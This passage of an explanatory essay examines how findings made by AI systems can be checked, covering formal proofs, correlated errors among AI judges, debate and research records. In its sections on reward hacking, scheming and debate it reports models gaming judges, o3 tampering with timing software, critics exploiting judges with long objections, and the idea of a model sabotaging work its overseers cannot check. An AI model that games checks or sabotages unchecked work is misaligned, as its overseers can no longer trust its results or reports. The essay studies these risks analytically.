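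ART will be harder to test, because nobody knows what it does. To find out whether the enzyme is active, biologists would normally purify it, give it RNA and look for new DNA. If DNA appeared, they would repeat the test with a disabled version of the enzyme, to check that nothing else in the tube had made the DNA. If no DNA appeared, the enzyme might be inactive, or it might need the partner protein, a different RNA or other conditions. This is Collins's regress again, since the biologists can't be sure the test works until they have seen the enzyme do something.

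Researchers could also delete the array from the phage and see whether the phage does worse. If the phage did worse, they would still have to find out why. If it did as well as before, the system might matter only in another host, or against a rival virus absent from the laboratory. A Lean proof either passes the kernel or fails, but a biologist can almost always propose another experiment and, like Avery's critics, has to decide when to stop.

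AI systems can take over some of this work. In an example from the same post, Claude took 23 minutes to analyse a contract laboratory's raw measurements of a chemical sample and put its purity at 96.4%. The laboratory's own report, which had taken four days, gave 96.33%. But somebody still has to grow the bacteria and purify the enzyme, and faster searches add to the findings waiting to be tested. If each of the 19 reports from Claude's 21-hour search took one scientist two months to test, testing them all would take more than three years.

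CRISPR took much longer. Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues in Osaka described its repeats in 1987 and said they did not know their function. In 2007, experiments showed that the repeats help bacteria resist phages, and in 2012 biologists turned the system into a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places.

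## Which checks carry over to AI findings

Biologists took 20 years to find out what CRISPR's repeats do, but mathematicians had a certificate for the Riemann proof after one day. Much of the difference comes from the checks available to them. This table compares the main check in each of the eight cases.

| Case | Check | What it requires | What it certifies | What it leaves open | Time to acceptance | Works for AI findings now? |
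|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiments | Chance decides who gets which treatment | Enough subjects, hidden assignments | The treatment makes a difference | Why it works | More than 50 years from Fisher's first advocacy | Yes, but slowly |
| DNA as the genetic material | Chemical and biological tests with different weaknesses | Skilled laboratories, shared organisms | Which substance carries the trait | Traces of other substances | 8 to 15 years | Yes, at the full cost of the laboratory work |
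| Gravitational waves | Planted signals and time shifts | Two detectors, realistic test signals | How often the method misses signals or raises false alarms | Faults that affect both detectors | Weber: rejected after 6 years. LIGO: 5 months | Partly, for testing AI reviewers on known errors |
| Computer proofs | A proof assistant | A formal statement and a formal proof | The proof establishes the statement | Whether the statement means what people think | 29 and 16 years | Yes |
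| Genetic association studies | A strict threshold and replication | Very large samples, a fixed list of tests | The association is not luck | Shared bias, the mechanism | About 11 years | Yes, on data the AI system has not searched |
| Protein structure | Blind prediction | Answers nobody has published | The method's accuracy on similar problems | Accuracy on new kinds of problem | 26 years to build the contest, then almost none | Yes, while laboratories supply new answers |
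| AI proofs of 2026 | Several separate kernels, and experts who read the statement | Lean code, a vetted statement | The theorem is true | Why it is true, and whether any written paper is right | 1 day for the Riemann hypothesis | Yes |
| AI findings in the laboratory | Experiments on each part of the claim | Laboratory time, specialists | One part of the claim at a time | What ART does, and who saw it first | A-Lab: disputed within about a year. ART: still open | Partly |

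None of these checks requires trusting whoever made the claim. Lean's kernel would have checked Alpöge's proof the same way no matter who wrote it, and CASP's assessors score models without knowing which team made them. People still have to trust somebody, such as the staff who keep the envelopes sealed or the experts who read a formal statement. With AI findings, they often have to trust the company that made the claim. For example, Anthropic's own scientists did the laboratory tests on ART, and an outsider would need a laboratory to repeat them.

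The checks differ widely in the time and money they take. Con-leche took three minutes to check the Riemann proof, while the Wellcome Trust's scans for seven diseases cost £9 million. They also differ in whether anyone knows the right answer before the check begins. CASP's organisers do, so they can measure directly how often a method is right. Nobody does for a new theorem, but a formal proof contains everything a computer needs to check it. Clinical trials and genome scans have neither a known answer nor a formal proof, so they depend on large samples and probabilities. ART also has neither, and nobody yet knows what a trial of it should measure.

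### More claims than anyone can test

Scientists had too little capacity to check findings even before AI agents arrived. Mo cites a 2015 project that could replicate only 36% of a set of psychology studies, and a survey of about 1,500 scientists in which more than 70% said they had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment.

AI adds to the backlogs of papers that need reviewers and hypotheses that need experiments. Mo notes that the largest machine-learning conferences now receive tens of thousands of submissions. Ma reports that one automated research system wrote a manuscript that scored above a workshop's average acceptance threshold for human papers, so reviewers can't assume machine-written papers will look bad. AI also produced OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers and the 18 other reports from the search that found ART faster than people could check them.

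A source can make too many claims to test individually and still be useful, because for most purposes it is enough to have checked the source thoroughly on a sample. AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million protein structures, and nobody will test most of them by experiment. Biologists can still use them because CASP and the calibrated confidence scores show how far to trust them.

This works only if the sample is fair. Mo imagines a biology laboratory whose AI system suggests 10,000 variants of a compound, of which 1% reflect quirks in the data and have no biological effect. A laboratory that tested 100 variants at random would expect to waste one test. But laboratories test the variants that look best, and if the quirks push the bad suggestions to the top of the ranking, all 100 tests could be wasted. The laboratory would then also badly underestimate how reliable the system is overall.

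How much work a check takes also depends on who has to repeat it. Ma notes that every careful reader of a prose paper has to repeat the check, whereas one run of a proof-checking kernel can be enough for everybody. This is a large part of why a high volume of results is easier to handle in formal mathematics than in other fields.

### AI checkers that make the same mistakes

An obvious way to clear a backlog is to have several AI systems check each paper. Suppose that each of three checkers misses 20% of errors. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that for half of all errors they fail as one, perhaps because they learned the same misconception, so that whatever one misses they all miss. The share that gets past all three is then

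½ × 20% + ½ × 0.8% = 10.4%.

Out of 1,000 errors, the checkers would miss 104 instead of 8, and adding more of them would hardly help.

| Number of checkers | Errors all of them miss, if independent | Errors all of them miss, if they fail as one for half of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

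Statisticians can express this overlap as a number of independent votes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the judges are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent judges would all have failed on fewer than one. People shared errors too, but less strongly.

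Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. By the formula above, their three verdicts were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten verdicts from five smaller models, each given two kinds of prompt, were equivalent to about 3.5.

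Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions flawed questions as one possible reason why GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently chose the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, though its sample was too small to show that they did so more often than chance. Flawed questions are unlikely to explain all of the overlap, because it appears on so many different tests.

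A majority vote can be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but counting votes could not show which one.

Choosing models that differ more from one another helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how different 38 models are by measuring how well a file-compression program could exploit patterns common to their answers. The most different pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled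 the amount of independent evidence. But the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok, so the added independence did not make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy.

Most of these studies used short questions with fixed answers, and refereeing a paper is a very different task. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) comes closer because it had models judge whole proofs in advanced mathematics. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. A smaller model accepted 251 invalid proofs but rejected only 17 valid ones. A journal that used either model as its only referee would publish many invalid proofs. Adding a different kind of check, such as a kernel or a laboratory test, would work better because it shares no training data with a language model and is unlikely to fail for the same reasons.

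### When the source learns to pass the check

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system in training learns to score well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind produced it deliberately (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and had a weaker AI judge read its solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the model's reward increased with the number of "correct" votes. The researchers also had the right answers, but used them only to monitor the experiment.

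The model got better at mathematics at first, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept, so the judge's verdicts became less and less informative. Scientists normally have no answer key. Without one, researchers would have seen only the rising reward and might have concluded that training was going well.

In both human fraud and reward hacking, a false result passes a check, but fraud usually requires somebody who intends to deceive. Samuel Soal chose to insert extra numbers into his lists, and he risked his reputation by doing so. Reward hacking requires no such decision, because training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Training can also test a judge's weaknesses thousands of times, which few human cheats could do without someone noticing. When a company releases the trained model, every user gets a copy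 with the same flaws.

Being able to run a model repeatedly under controlled conditions gives researchers one advantage over the people who investigated Soal. Mo describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 to make a program faster. The model instead tampered with the software that timed the program. When METR asked it ten times whether this was what the user wanted, it answered "no" every time. METR also found that reward hacking was 43 times as common when models could see how the scoring worked.

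That is a good argument for keeping scientific checks out of training and hiding their details from the systems they test, as CASP does with its structures. Once a check becomes a training target, passing it is much weaker evidence, just as Chang's free R value stopped being a fair test once his group had worked to lower it. Formal proof is an exception, because a model trained to satisfy a sound kernel can succeed only by writing valid proofs, though someone still has to check that it proves the right statement.

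### Claims without a cheap test

For some claims, nobody has a proof-checking kernel, a contest or an affordable experiment. Many of them concern AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Finding ways to check these claims is urgent because a leading proposal for solving alignment is to have AI agents do much of the research.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a measurement, such as a program's speed, and anyone can see whether the number went up. In what he calls normal science, people can test a hypothesis against data or check a proof. But in conceptual research, which includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, they mostly have to think about whether the argument is right, and Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker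 record at this. He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, and he hopes that AI systems can safely do much of that part and that the results will help people evaluate the conceptual part.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Experts can evaluate an AI-written safety argument as an output by reading it and looking for mistakes, perhaps with help from other AI systems. He suspects that such help has limits. For example, it seems hard to give ordinary online workers enough assistance to judge new research in string theory. People can evaluate the process by studying the AI system that wrote the argument. They can test it on problems whose answers they know, or examine its internal workings, and then judge how far to trust it on problems they cannot check. In practice, most evaluation combines the two.

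Evaluating the process is a form of calibration, so good results on known cases may not carry over to new ones. AI poses another danger, which Carlsmith calls scheming. A system deliberately working against its overseers might do honest work on problems they can check and sabotage the rest.

Even honest systems could mislead people. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research includes many tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. AI agents' work on these tasks could contain undetected errors that lead people to release a dangerous system, believing it is safe. They add that researchers can't release a powerful system just to see whether it does serious harm, so researchers have to combine indirect evidence from many studies, which may share assumptions and come from copies of the same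 AI model. If the errors of ten such studies had a correlation of 0.5, the formula for judges suggests that the ten would be worth fewer than two independent studies.

Forecasts about the near future are easier to check. A forecast about next year is a blind prediction, and after a few hundred of them anyone can see whether events that a system rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. But nobody can score a forecast about 2060 until then. A good record on next year's elections is weak evidence that a system can forecast 2060 well, because the causes that matter over decades may be different.

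Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, has warned for years that AI may be especially bad at philosophy and long-term strategy. AI training needs either huge amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and these fields have neither. People also don't understand well how philosophers make progress, so it is unclear what an AI system should learn to imitate. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, Dai discussed whether AI systems' wisdom will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

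The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more hopeful. He accepts that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable, but thinks AI could still do good philosophy. That seems possible, since human philosophers also learn without an answer key. But the practical difficulty in Dai's argument remains, because people would have no reliable way to tell an AI system that had learned to reason well about ethics from one that had only learned to sound as though it did.

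### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a possible solution in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which has the better case. A judge who can't find a flaw in a long argument alone can often recognise it when the other side points it out. Telling the truth is the best way to win if false claims are harder to defend than true ones.

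The latest experiment with human judges found an encouraging but modest effect. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific topic, then to choose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the two answers. Guessing at random would give 50%, so the debates moved people from somewhat below chance to somewhat above it. They started below chance partly because the experiment was designed so that about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. Groups that combined their judgements in a weighted vote reached 65.3%.

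AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why such results vary. In its version of debate, one model answers a programming or logic problem and another criticises the answer. This helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Further rounds of argument made no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single good critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the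 explanation is plausible because a critic can, for example, point to an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through that input.

Debate can also reduce reward hacking. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their training experiment, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when trained on the right answers. However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every time by writing longer and longer objections, so the researchers had to cap them at 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless someone restricts the debaters.

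People are also vulnerable to such tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon or a logical fallacy. On average, this moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a system to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

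Another objection, the obfuscated arguments problem, is theoretical. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many difficult steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the opponent assign each step a probability instead of searching for the mistake. If an argument needs 20 independent steps and the opponent gives each a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). The first debater must then pick a step and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that step. An honest opponent can defeat a false argument this way, but some true arguments may also lose, because small changes in the probabilities change their conclusions too much.

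Debate has worked best on questions where the judge can verify a specific objection. In philosophy, the judge may fully understand an objection and still not know whether it succeeds, so debate may be least useful for philosophical claims, even though they most need checking.

### Records instead of reputations

Another response is to build institutions that make AI research easier to inspect. Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, describes a shared record in which AI agents publish their data, analyses and arguments. Nobody can alter a published entry, so an agent must correct a mistake by publishing a new entry and explaining what it replaces. For each argument, agents must list the assumptions and link the claims to specific evidence, down to a single cell in a table. They must also state the argument's purpose, because evidence that justifies a cheap follow-up experiment may be far too weak to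 justify treating a patient.

Such a record would have helped with several earlier disputes. If Weber's group had kept one, for example, physicists could have seen when he chose his threshold for a signal. Software can verify that an agent has filled in the field for assumptions, but not that it has listed the right ones. Pratt deliberately leaves all judgements of quality to the people and agents who use the record. The demonstration uses invented research, so it shows that the format works but not that it catches errors.

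Mo's observable workflows would add a log of how the agents work. She would also make a named person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. She acknowledges that this would be expensive, could expose private data and might disadvantage small laboratories. Scientists might also avoid risky ideas if a permanent log recorded every failed attempt.

The logs will be too long for people to read in full, so AI systems would have to read most of them. Mo objects to relying on this because people would need a reason to trust the AI readers, and each check would need another until a human decided. But a test on known cases can also end this series of checks. People could plant realistic faults in a sample of logs, much as LIGO planted signals in its data, and count how many the AI readers find.

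### Do existing standards already suffice?

Arguably, science needs no new standards for AI, because the old ones never depended on where a claim came from. For example, in 2021, neural networks at DeepMind found patterns in the mathematics of knots that suggested new theorems. Mathematicians then proved the theorems, and nobody needed to know how the networks had found the patterns.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* with a different argument. Many researchers have tried to make AI systems trustworthy by explaining their decisions, often with a second, simpler model that imitates the first. But a system that a simpler model could imitate perfectly would not have been hard to understand, and an imperfect imitation may give a wrong explanation in the cases that matter. Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts instead test a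 system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. People could then rely on the system because it performs consistently, without understanding how it works.

The table largely supports this view. Randomised trials and proof assistants can check AI findings the same way they check any others, and blind contests worked for AlphaFold without any change to the scoring. A field that has such a check should probably just use it.

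The argument is weaker for the rest of the scientific literature. Most papers never go through a trial or a proof assistant. Readers accept them provisionally, partly because of the author's effort and reputation, and partly because the author and the referee are unlikely to have made the same mistake. These reasons rarely appear in lists of scientific standards, but they depend on the source, and AI weakens all of them. A biology journal that receives ten AI-generated hypotheses a year can require an experiment for each. If it receives 10,000, somebody has to choose which ones to test, and the existing standards don't cover that choice.
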